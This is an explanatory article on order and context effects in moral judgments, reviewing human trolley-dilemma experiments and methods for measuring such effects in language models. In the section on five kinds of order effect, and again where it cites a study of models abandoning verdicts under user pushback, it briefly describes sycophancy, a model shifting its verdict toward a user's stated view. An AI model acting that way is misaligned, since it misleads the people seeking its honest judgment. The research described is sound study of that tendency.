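# Order and context effects when language models judge moral dilemmas in sequence

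## What is an order effect, and how does a language model judge cases in sequence?

Philosophers and psychologists who study moral judgment often use two short stories about a runaway trolley. In Switch, the trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge in 1976. In both stories, one person dies and five are saved, yet people tend to accept diverting the trolley and to reject pushing the man. They also judge Switch more harshly if they have just judged Push, even though the Switch story is the same. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) traces this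 pattern through a series of earlier experiments.

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice too, and researchers test them on the same kinds of dilemma. It is harder than it looks to ask whether a model's verdict on Switch also depends on what came before, partly because "order effect" has several meanings and partly because a model receives a sequence of cases in a way that no human respondent does.

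### The basic terms

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the same material appears. The standard test compares Push-then-Switch with Switch-then-Push, using the same two texts and the same question each time.

A context effect is any change in a judgment caused by other material present when the judge makes it. An order effect is a context effect that depends on the order in which the material appears. Suppose a model rates Switch more harshly when Push appears in the same message, and equally harshly whichever case comes first. Push then has a context effect on the verdict about Switch, but there is no order effect.

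Wiegmann and colleagues define an order effect slightly differently. For them, one occurs when a case receives a different verdict immediately after another case than it receives on its own. In a survey that shows one case per page, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because a respondent who gets Switch first has not yet read Push. The difference matters when a researcher gives a model both cases in a single message, because Push is then already in the model's input when it produces its verdict on Switch, even if Switch comes first.

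Carryover is the influence of an earlier case or answer on a later one in the same conversation. It can run in two directions. In assimilation the later judgment moves towards the earlier one, and in contrast it moves away. Wiegmann and colleagues, who call assimilation "transfer", give a numerical example on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement with the action) to +5 (strong agreement). A respondent rates the first case −4 and the second −2, while people who saw only the second case gave it +2 on average. The respondent's second rating has moved from the expected +2 in the direction of −4, so it counts as assimilation. Had she rated the second case +4, that would have been contrast. In general, write *b* for the average rating of the second case alone, *r*₁ for the rating of the first case and *r*₂ for the rating of the second:

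- assimilation: *r*₂ − *b* has the same sign as *r*₁ − *b*
- contrast: *r*₂ − *b* has the opposite sign to *r*₁ − *b*

This is only a rough test for a single person, because the baseline comes from other people. Someone who would have rated the second case −2 anyway looks the same as someone influenced by the first case. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can give the same model the second case alone, as many times as the budget allows.

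In reaching a verdict, a judge shows primacy if it gives more weight to the material that came first, and recency if it gives more weight to the material that came last. For example, a judge shows recency if its verdicts on Switch are harsher when the description ends with the death of the one person than when it ends with the rescue of the five.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. To write a reply, a language model takes in all the text so far, produces the next token, and adds it to the text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

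To a user, a chat looks like an exchange with something that remembers. Underneath, software sends the model a request for each reply, and by default each request stands alone. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes the requests as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells programmers to send the full history every time. An experimenter who wants verdicts on Push and then on Switch therefore proceeds like this:

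1. She sends a request that contains Push and a question about it.
2. The model returns a verdict.
3. She sends another request, which contains Push, the question, the model's verdict and now Switch with its own question.
4. The model returns a verdict on Switch.

At step 4 the model's input contains the full text of Push and whatever the model wrote about it, whereas a human respondent has only a memory of them. The experimenter also assembles this history herself, so she can edit it, which she can't do to a person's memory of their last answer. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. She could keep Push and delete the verdict, or replace "wrong" with "permissible" and see whether the verdict on Switch changes too.

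Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that each new request carries only the new message. The model still receives the earlier turns, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input as input.

A session is one conversation whose earlier text the model can read. A new session starts without that text. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation, so a verdict on Push in one session can't affect the next unless someone supplies it. If a program reopens a stored conversation a week later, it is still the same session because the model receives the old text again. Researchers who want independent verdicts give each case its own session. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did so in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, explicitly to keep one scenario from influencing another.

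Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, so several hundred short dilemmas fit comfortably. A program can also shorten a long history. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the technical reference for these requests, describes compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. After compaction, a model judging its hundredth dilemma may have only a summary of the first fifty.

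The other complication is that many current models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning can stay in the conversation. OpenAI's sample code appends it to the history along with the answer. An earlier case can then influence a later one through text that the experimenter never reads. Claude Opus 5, for example, returns its reasoning blocks without the text by default, according to Anthropic's guidance for programmers switching models. Reasoning also limits how experimenters can edit the history. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic rejects any request that changes an earlier message but still includes the model's reasoning from a later turn.

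### How the model's answer comes out

A model's verdict is better thought of as a distribution than as a fixed opinion, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. If you ask a model the same question about Switch in twenty new sessions, it may answer "permissible" fourteen times and "wrong" six times.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If a token has probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

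*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Take a model for which "permissible" has probability 0.7 and "wrong" 0.3. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature falls towards 0, the likelier answer takes everything. Even then a repeat can come out differently: Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that order made the difference.

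The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. The natural logarithm is about −0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and about −1.20 for 0.3, so values nearer to zero mean more likely tokens. Researchers like log-probabilities because they show shifts that the verdict alone does not. Suppose that placing Push first lowers the probability of "permissible" for Switch from 0.7 to 0.55. At temperature 0 the model answers "permissible" both times, but the log-probability falls from −0.36 to −0.60.

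Several of the newest commercial models no longer let researchers set the temperature or read log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove both from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that guide, cannot run without reasoning. Anthropic returns an error when a request sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5. Researchers can still use both tools with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With the other models, they have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Sauter and Schirmer give a model each scenario 60 times and estimate the probability of an action as the share of answers that choose it.

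### Five things that share a name

Writers on language models call at least five things "order effects" or treat them as closely related. The examples in the table all use the trolley problem.

| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| The order of cases | The model judges Switch after Push in one run and before Push in another. |
| The order of answer options | The question about Switch ends "(A) permissible, (B) wrong" or "(A) wrong, (B) permissible". |
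| The order of reasons within one case | The text mentions the five rescued people before the one who dies, or after. |
| The model's own earlier answer | The conversation already contains the model's verdict that pushing the man is wrong, or it does not. |
| A view that the user stated earlier | The user opens with "I think diverting the trolley is wrong", or with the opposite. |

Under the definitions above, an order effect in the strict sense can come only from changing the order of cases, options or reasons, because the material itself stays the same. An earlier answer or a user's opinion adds material, so its influence is a context effect. A model's tendency to move towards the view its user has stated is called sycophancy.

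The remedies also differ. An experimenter can average out the effect of answer order by asking every question with the options in both orders, as Sauter and Schirmer do. Averaging over the order of cases is also possible, but the two verdicts may disagree, and their mean may not show how a model judges Switch.

The five are easy to mix up in a single experiment. When a model judges Push and then Switch over two turns, both the Push case and the model's verdict on it come before Switch, and either could shift the verdict on Switch. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) shows how a researcher can separate some of these effects. A simulated user describes a dilemma and offers one consideration for an action and one against. The experimenters vary which comes first and, separately, whether both arrive in one message (single-turn)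 or in two messages with a reply from the model in between (multi-turn). In the multi-turn version, the model has already responded to one consideration before it receives the other, so both the order of the reasons and the model's earlier answer could affect the result. In other runs, the user says outright, "I think I should" or "I think I should not" do the thing.

Tennant and colleagues also point out that no study design can completely separate recency effects from a model's response to hints about the verdict a user wants. A user who raises a new objection late in a conversation may be hinting at that verdict. If the model gives the objection extra weight, it could be showing recency or responding to the hint.

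### When the facts change

None of the five changes what happens in the case, so they are suspect as reasons for a different verdict. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) similarly describes the wider family of framing effects in moral psychology as the influence of morally irrelevant differences in how a scenario is presented. By contrast, if the man on the footbridge turns out to have volunteered, that is a new fact, and ignoring it would make someone a worse judge.

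Moral judgments are open to revision when relevant facts come to light. In an example from Tennant and colleagues, a person ought to keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency, and now ought to break it. Their experiment uses relevant new information like this as a control. For instance, when a model advises a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, the user may reply that he has no internet connection and leaves in two hours. A model that never changed its judgments would show no order effects, but it would fail this control because it would ignore relevant information.

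A user's remark may or may not add to the case. "I think pushing him is wrong" adds nothing, but "I would have to push him in front of his daughter" adds the daughter's presence, even though it comes from the same user and may express the same wish.

The word "context" can cause confusion here because Sauter and Schirmer use "context sensitivity" for responses to changes in a scenario's content, such as whether a dilemma is about helping strangers or one's own family. Philosophers disagree about whether that change should alter the verdict. Some hold that we owe more to our own children, and others deny that kinship makes this kind of difference. Testing for order effects avoids this dispute, provided that each case reads the same in either position. Trolley cases often fail this condition in a small way. If Push begins "This time there is no side track", it cannot go first without a rewrite,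 which changes the wording along with the order.

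## How does order change human verdicts on dilemmas?

Psychologists have run order experiments on trolley cases since the 1990s, usually by randomly splitting people into two groups that judge the same stories in opposite orders. Order also affects answers in opinion polls. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* recounts how answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore shifted with the order of the questions. In trolley cases, however, the effect mostly goes in one direction.

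### Switch falls after Push, and Push hardly moves

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people sets of dilemmas ordered from the most acceptable action to the least, or the reverse. One set combined Switch with two medical cases in which a doctor saves five patients by killing a healthy person, either with a brain scan or by taking their organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases, while ratings of the medical cases barely changed. In a set made up only of trolley cases, order again changed ratings of Switch but not of Push. These comparisons come from a later reanalysis by Wiegmann and colleagues, and each group had only about thirty people. Petrinovich and O'Neill wrote that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

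Wiegmann and colleagues report that Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found the same pattern in 2008 with a yes-or-no question. Of the people who judged Switch first, 94% accepted diverting the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just judged Push. Acceptance of Push was 46% when it came first and 48% when it came second.

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, ran a stricter test, though order was not her main interest. Of her 336 participants, mostly Berkeley students, a third rated only Switch, a third rated only Push, and a third read both stories before rating either. In that last group, Switch averaged 4.59 on a six-point scale when it came first and 3.80 when it followed Push. Everyone in the group had read Push before rating Switch, so the difference can't be due to only some of them having read it. Switch averaged 4.42 among people who saw it alone,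 so Push did not lower the rating when it came second.

Wiegmann and colleagues found the largest effect. They placed three more cases between Push and Switch, so that each story differed only slightly from the one before. In all five, one person dies and three railway workers are saved. Twenty-five people started with Push, went on to a case where a button drops the man through a trapdoor onto the track, then to two cases involving a second train, and finished with Switch. Another 25 read the cases in reverse. The average rating for Push was 2.16 in both groups, but the average for Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. About seven in ten people approved of Switch when it came first, and about seven in ten disapproved when it came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected diverting the train at the end. Initial approval was much less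 likely to persist. Of the 17 people who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of Push at the end.

The team suspected that the small steps made the effect so strong, because no single case looked different enough from the last to justify a new verdict. They did not test this directly, but later experiments that put Switch straight after Push did find smaller drops, including those in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) and *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (Wiegmann and Okan, 2012). All ratings below are on six-point scales, where higher means more approval.

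| Experiment | Switch first or alone | Switch after Push | Push first | Push after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombrozo | 4.59 | 3.80 | not reported | not reported |
| Wiegmann and colleagues, with three cases in between | 4.08 | 2.68 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Wiegmann and Okan, first experiment | 4.02 | 3.28 | not tested | not tested |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann, first experiment | 4.40 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
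| Wiegmann and Waldmann, fifth experiment | 4.52 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 2.70 |

*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) reports the same result in an independent sample of 162 people. Ratings of Switch fell by 0.60 standard deviations when it followed Push, but ratings of Push did not change reliably with order. Professional philosophers show order effects too. This is a good record for a finding in moral psychology, although Wiegmann was involved in most of the experiments.

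### Where the pattern breaks

Wiegmann and colleagues first described the asymmetry with the rule that order affects only actions that people normally approve of, and only when they come straight after an action that people reject. Their own trapdoor case did not fit this rule, because people who saw it alone slightly disapproved of it, yet its rating still dropped sharply when it followed Push. The team then loosened the rule to require only that the second case be less objectionable than the first.

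Ratings of Switch may also rise when another case comes first. Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush, in which a bystander pushes three people off the track to safety and the train runs on to kill a man further along. Switch's average rating was 4.28 when it came first and 4.69 after PosPush. The evidence is weak because the difference is statistically significant only under a one-tailed test, which tests for a rise but not a fall.

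The most serious exception comes from law. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, asked members of the British public to decide pairs of invented court cases. The first pair showed much the same order effect as Push and Switch. In both cases, a hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can save two others, and the court must decide whether this is lawful. One patient has multiple sclerosis and the other has depression. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the application, compared with 39 of 101 when it came second. Most people refused the application from the patient with depression in either position.

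The second pair was about shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat one of the crew. In one version all three draw lots, and the captain loses and accepts his death. In the other, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice in his sleep. Participants scored how reasonable the survivors' defence was, from 0 to 100. The apprentice version scored 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it came after the captain version, whose own score changed little with order. Here order mainly affected the version people already disliked, and moved its score away from that of the version before it, which is contrast rather than assimilation. Troop and Lagnado repeated the finding with new participants. When people saw only the apprentice version, 72 of 102 convicted, compared with 90 of 98 when they saw it after the captain version.

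### Five explanations

One explanation is that emotion carries over from one dilemma to the next. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a fast emotional reaction makes people reject Push, while slower weighing of costs and benefits makes them accept Switch. If the horror of Push lingers, people will judge the next dilemma more harshly. Weighing costs and benefits in Switch leaves no feeling behind to weaken the horror of Push, so the theory accounts for the asymmetry. It also implies that other upsetting material should lower approval of Switch.

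Wiegmann and Okan tested that implication. Some participants read about a brother and sister who have sex, and others read a newspaper report of a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in a computer game. Neither story affected ratings of Switch, although Push lowered them as usual. One could object that disgust at incest is the wrong kind of emotion, but that objection is harder to make against a further experiment, in which the researchers changed Push so that killing the man saves nobody. That version is surely no less horrible, yet Switch averaged 4.26 after it, close to its baseline of 4.40. Apparently the first case has to trade some lives for others to lower ratings of Switch.

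A second explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned one killing for the sake of several lives may feel obliged to condemn the next. Taken alone, this predicts that approval of Push should rise after Switch as much as approval of Switch falls after Push. Its defenders can answer that Push seems so clearly wrong that people will not change their verdict on it, whereas they are less certain about Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a similar idea, that the verdicts that move are those near the middle of the scale, where people are less sure. They raised the number of lives saved from three to 1,000, which brought ratings of Push close to the midpoint and moved ratings of Switch towards firm approval. Push should then have become the case that moves, but it did not. Approval of Switch still fell after Push, by about as much as before.

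Wiegmann and Okan also found that ratings of Switch fell just as far when people only read Push first as when they also rated it. The drop doesn't seem to require a recorded rating for people to stay consistent with, though they may well have judged Push silently.

Perhaps a principle carries over from one case to the next. Push might bring "do not kill" to mind, while Switch brings up no principle as definite. Wiegmann and Okan tried to supply the missing principle by making students justify their verdict on Switch, and in another experiment by starting with a case where the only choice is whether to rescue three people or one. Neither step changed the later ratings. As they point out, this doesn't rule out the explanation, because "save the greater number" may be a weaker principle than "do not kill".

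Wiegmann and Waldmann's own explanation looks at the causal structure of each case. They compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of a fork, in which most people see four prongs unless they have just looked at a clear drawing of three. Their theory works in steps:

1. In Switch, diverting the train has two separate effects. It saves the people on the main track, and it kills the person on the side track. Someone can attend to either effect without the other, and most people who see Switch alone attend to the rescue.
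2. In Push there is a single chain, from the push to the man's death to the rescue. Nobody can trace the path to the rescue without passing through the death.
3. A person who has just judged Push has the path from action to death in mind. Switch contains such a path too, so the person's attention shifts to it and Switch looks worse.
4. A person who has just judged Switch has a direct path from action to rescue in mind. Push contains no such path, so nothing carries over.

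The theory also requires the two cases to get clearly different ratings on their own, since otherwise there is little room for change.

PosPush is a good test of the theory. It is also a single chain, but the rescue comes first and the death follows from it. The theory therefore predicts that Push and PosPush will not affect each other's ratings, even though both involve shoving people and their ratings are far apart. Ratings from 138 people matched this prediction. PosPush averaged 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push, and Push's ratings barely changed either. If horror at Push had lingered, it should have lowered the ratings for PosPush.

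Wiegmann and Waldmann also found the effect outside trolley dilemmas, using stories about a fire, a shark and a gas leak. In the harsher shark story, for instance, a bystander shoots a man on a pier so that he falls in and the shark eats him instead of three swimmers. In the milder one, the bystander makes a noise that sends the shark towards another swimmer. Across all three settings, ratings of the milder versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 after a harsher one, while ratings of the harsher versions did not shift. The pattern was much the same when the two stories came from different settings. This supports the idea that something more abstract than trains and bridges carries over, but it doesn't show whether that is causal structure or emotion, because the harsher stories are also more upsetting.

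Some results fit the causal theory badly. The pointless push has a path from action to death that people could carry over to Switch, yet it doesn't change their verdicts on Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann could reply that their theory covers only dilemmas, and that killing a man for nothing isn't a dilemma. The lifeboat cases are harder to explain, because in both the sailors survive by means of a death. The theory therefore seems to predict no change in verdicts, and it has no obvious way to predict contrast.

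The fifth explanation is contrast, which dates back to work by the psychologist Allen Parducci in 1968. On this view, people judge a deed against others they have in mind, so a misdeed looks milder beside a worse one. Diverting a trolley should therefore look better after Push, but it looks worse in every experiment in the table. The lifeboat result does fit, since secretly killing a sleeping apprentice looks worse beside a fair draw.

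Troop and Lagnado tested whether the captain's case affects verdicts simply by alerting people to the possibility of drawing lots. They had a prosecutor mention the idea in the apprentice case, first in neutral terms and then, in a separate study, through the true story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving survivors drew lots. Of those who read the *Essex* speech, 37% later named a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of those who read a neutral speech. Yet 68% convicted, compared with 63%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Group discussion of the case made no clear difference either. Nobody has yet explained why judging the captain's case changes verdicts when hearing about the lottery has no clear effect.

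### Sacrificing teacups

Mihailov and colleagues tested whether emotion or causal structure explains the order effect by making the cases less emotional. They first replaced Push with the trapdoor, which kills the man by remote control. Even so, the gap between the two cases was larger when Switch came first, and the researchers count this against the emotional explanation. The evidence is weak, because order did not reliably change judgments of either case when they looked at each separately, and dropping a man to his death still provokes emotion. The effect was also weaker, as the emotional explanation would predict.

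Their next experiments used teacups instead of people. In the teacup version of Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone diverts it so that it smashes one. In the version of Push, someone stops a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in the trolley cases, but nobody gets hurt. The order effect should therefore persist if causal structure drives it and disappear if emotion does.

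Order made no difference when 333 people judged whether the action broke a household rule against breaking cups. But when another 311 people judged whether one cup should be broken to save five, order changed both verdicts. They found diverting the train 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable if they had first judged the case of throwing the cup, and throwing the cup 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable if they had first judged the case of diverting the train.

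Neither theory predicted this. Emotion can't easily explain an order effect in a dilemma about crockery. The causal theory can explain why diverting the train lost support, but it implies that judgments of throwing the cup should not have changed. A wish to be consistent fits the results better, since few people feel strongly enough about a thrown cup to resist changing their judgment in either direction. But it doesn't easily explain why the question about breaking a rule produced no effect. The wording of the question can't fully explain the difference either, because in a final experiment with human victims, judgments of Switch shifted after Push on both questions, though only marginally on the one about breaking a rule.

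Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the things sacrificed have no rights, and that people may anchor on whichever rating they give first. They call the two-way effect a puzzle and want to see it replicated. Their experiments suggest that emotion is unnecessary for an order effect, but don't show that causal structure is enough to produce the asymmetry.

### Seeing the cases together

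Judging two cases together can also change verdicts, whichever comes first. In Lombrozo's experiment, the gap between Switch and Push was 2.03 points when different people rated each case, and 1.57 when the same people had read both. Participants had also answered six questions, about acts such as lying, torture and murder, that measured how far they judged acts by their results. The gap narrowed only among the half who leaned more towards results. Lombrozo concludes that comparing the cases helps people apply principles they already hold. However, part of the narrowing is an order effect, since the rating for Switch fell only among people who read Push first.

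Judging two acts together can reverse how people rank them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 people in all, that compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing worse when they rated them together. The reversal appeared both between different groups and within the same people.

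Consumer research has found similar reversals, which are often explained by the difficulty of judging some features alone. The number of lives saved may be one such feature. People may not know how much weight to give forty lives saved until they compare it with four, whereas killing someone with your own hands seems terrible without any comparison. Landy and colleagues found that the type of task matters too. The direct killing came out as the better act more often in a matching task, where people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good, than when people chose between the acts or rated them. The researchers take this to support the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task, rather than recall one they already have.

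Running each order equally often, the usual precaution against order effects, does not remove this kind of reversal. Everyone who rates the acts together sees both, in either order, so a researcher can detect the reversal only by also testing people who see just one act.

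## How can an order effect in a model be told from noise?

Suppose a model calls Switch permissible in one session but wrong in another, where it has just judged Push. The change could be an order effect like the one found in humans, but it could also be chance, because the software draws each answer at random. The model may also favour the letter that happens to stand for "wrong". A sound experiment has to separate the effect of order from both chance and letter preference.

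### The design

For two cases, a researcher needs four conditions:

1. Switch alone
2. Push alone
3. Push, then Switch
4. Switch, then Push

Every condition has many runs, each in a new session. The wording of each case stays the same throughout. If the model answers with letters, "A" means "permissible" in half the runs and "wrong" in the other half, because models often favour a particular letter or position in the list.

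Comparing conditions 3 and 4 shows whether order changes the verdict on Switch, and comparing each with condition 1 shows which verdict changed. When the cases arrive in separate messages, the model judges Switch in condition 4 before it sees Push, so its verdicts should match those in condition 1. If they don't, something else differs between the two conditions, such as an instruction that mentions a second case. When both cases arrive in one message, only conditions 1 and 2 give verdicts that the other case can't influence.

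Many studies use only part of this design. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse and presents each pair in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. This balances out a preference for whichever situation comes first, but it doesn't show how a model would judge either one alone. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, includes that baseline by also asking each question in a separate prompt without the earlier questions and answers.

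Extra runs don't make up for missing counterbalancing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models answered the same moral questions repeatedly at temperature 1, and 40% of the repeated combinations of question and wording got the same answer every time. If a model strongly prefers the letter "A", a hundred runs with the same labels will just repeat that preference.

A researcher can also replay one conversation and change a single part of it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this to measure how models respond when a user disputes their moral verdicts. Their control deletes only the user's objection, and they count only the flips beyond those in the control as its effect. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed a single token. He asked models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess a game?", and fixed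 the first answer as "Yes" or "No". The same method would work for the Push and Switch dilemmas.

### How often verdicts flip when nothing changes

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict reverses when one irrelevant feature changes. The noise floor is the flip rate when nothing changes and the researcher just runs the same prompt again. If a model accepts a case with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability

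2*p*(1 − *p*)

because either run may be the one that accepts. Take a model that accepts Switch 70% of the time in either order. It has no order effect at all, yet its verdict flips in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of paired runs. The noise floor is highest, at 50%, for a model that is evenly split, and falls to 9.5% for one that accepts the case 95% of the time.

The amount of noise that remains at temperature 0 varies by model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four models as judges of other models' answers, with ten runs each at temperature 0. The flip rate was lowest for a Claude Haiku model, at 0.13%, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at between 5% and 10%.

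Suppose a real order effect lowers acceptance of Switch from 0.7 when it comes first to 0.55 when it follows Push. Two runs, one from each order, will disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.48. The noise floors for the two orders are 0.42 and 0.495, which average 0.4575. A 15-point drop in acceptance therefore raises the flip rate by only 2.25 percentage points. With two possible verdicts, the increase is always the square of the change in acceptance, so flip rates are a poor way to detect modest order effects in a single case. Comparing the two acceptance rates directly works better.

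Telling an order effect from noise takes many runs. For acceptance rates near 0.7, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two orders is about 28 points with 20 runs per order. It is about 16 points with 60 runs, the number Sauter and Schirmer used for each scenario. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 650 runs per order.

The formula also assumes independent runs, but a model's two judgments of the same case in one conversation are not independent. Huang and Zhang sometimes planted a bare verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its own draws. When asked again without pushback, models abandoned that verdict about half as often as independent draws would predict. The noise floor for a multi-turn experiment therefore has to be measured in conversations of the same kind.

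### Flip rate and average shift

The average shift is the net change in verdicts across all cases. It can be zero even when many verdicts flip. If a new order changes the verdict on ten dilemmas out of a hundred from "permissible" to "wrong" and on another ten from "wrong" to "permissible", the flip rate is 20% but the average shift is zero.

Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) shows that an average score can stay almost the same between runs while many individual judgments change. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide which of two models had better answered each of 500 requests, mostly about coding and mathematics. Repeating the whole procedure at temperature 0 moved the average score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) for 21.2% of the requests. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in one model's favour and 49 in the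 other's, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

Yorke measures the effect of changing instructions by taking the flip rate between two sets of instructions and subtracting their average noise floor. When the new instructions put accuracy first, the average score barely moved, but outcomes changed for 26.9% of requests, 6.7 points more than reruns alone would explain. The same subtraction suits order experiments. With only two possible verdicts, it gives the average squared change in acceptance, so opposite changes add up instead of cancelling, as they could in a simple average over many dilemmas. Among people, for example, Switch loses approval after Push and may gain some after PosPush.

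Yorke's noise floors also ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%, depending on the instructions, and were lowest when the model gave its verdict without reasoning first. Researchers should therefore measure the floor separately in each order. A model might be more consistent about Switch after Push than before it, and the subtraction would include that difference in the measured order effect.

Average shifts also have a noise floor, though usually a much smaller one. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that rerunning a set of triage dilemmas unchanged moved the results by 1.1 points on average, compared with 15.0 points for the influences under study.

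### Trivial edits as a yardstick

An order effect may exceed the noise floor and still be no larger than the effect of rewording a sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effect of trivial rewording. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A separate model made one small edit to each post. Four models judged the original and edited posts, choosing among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault".

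Changing a trivial detail flipped 6.9% of verdicts, removing a sentence flipped 7.9%, and adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, flipped 8.1%. The overall rate was 7.5%. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%.

| Model | Flips after trivial edits | Posts with any disagreement in three unedited runs | Estimated disagreement between two unedited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
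| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 8.9% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the middle column of percentages as their noise floor and conclude that the effect of trivial edits is largely within it. That floor is too high because it is based on three runs, which have more chances to disagree than two, whereas each edited post is run once and compared with the majority verdict on the original. When one run in three differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the rate for pairs is about two-thirds as high. The last column of the table shows the corrected rate. Compared with reruns at this rate, trivial edits flipped GPT-4.1's verdicts almost three times as often and flipped Claude's noticeably more often than reruns would, but made no visible difference for DeepSeek.

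For posts like these, an order effect that flips 8% of verdicts is about as large as the effect of adding a trivial detail, such as the weather. The figure doesn't transfer directly to trolley cases, because flips were concentrated in posts on which a model's verdict already varied between reruns. To get a baseline for Push and Switch, an experimenter should make trivial edits to those two cases and measure how often the verdicts flip.

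### The QQ equality

Flip rates and average shifts show that order matters without showing how. Psychologists have found a regularity in opinion polls that seems to offer a clue. In September 1997, Gallup asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half got the Clinton question first and half got the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the combined answers of everyone who said yes or no to both:

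| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

Order clearly mattered. Clinton did about five points better when he came second, and Gore did about nine points worse. But the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions, the sum of the middle two rows, was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The QQ equality ("QQ" is short for "quantum question") is the claim that this share is the same in both orders:

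*p*(A yes, then B no) + *p*(A no, then B yes) = *p*(B yes, then A no) + *p*(B no, then A yes)

Ordinary probability theory doesn't require this, since different people answered in each order. But Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report in *Quantum Cognition* that it held closely across 70 national surveys in the United States.

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. The simplest version represents a person's opinion as an arrow on a flat surface. Each question has two perpendicular lines, one for "yes" and one for "no", and answering moves the arrow onto one of them. The closer the arrow already is to a line, the more likely that answer is. If the "yes" lines of the two questions are at an angle *θ*, the second answer differs from the first with probability sin²*θ*, whichever question comes first. Wang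 and Busemeyer prove the equality for any number of dimensions.

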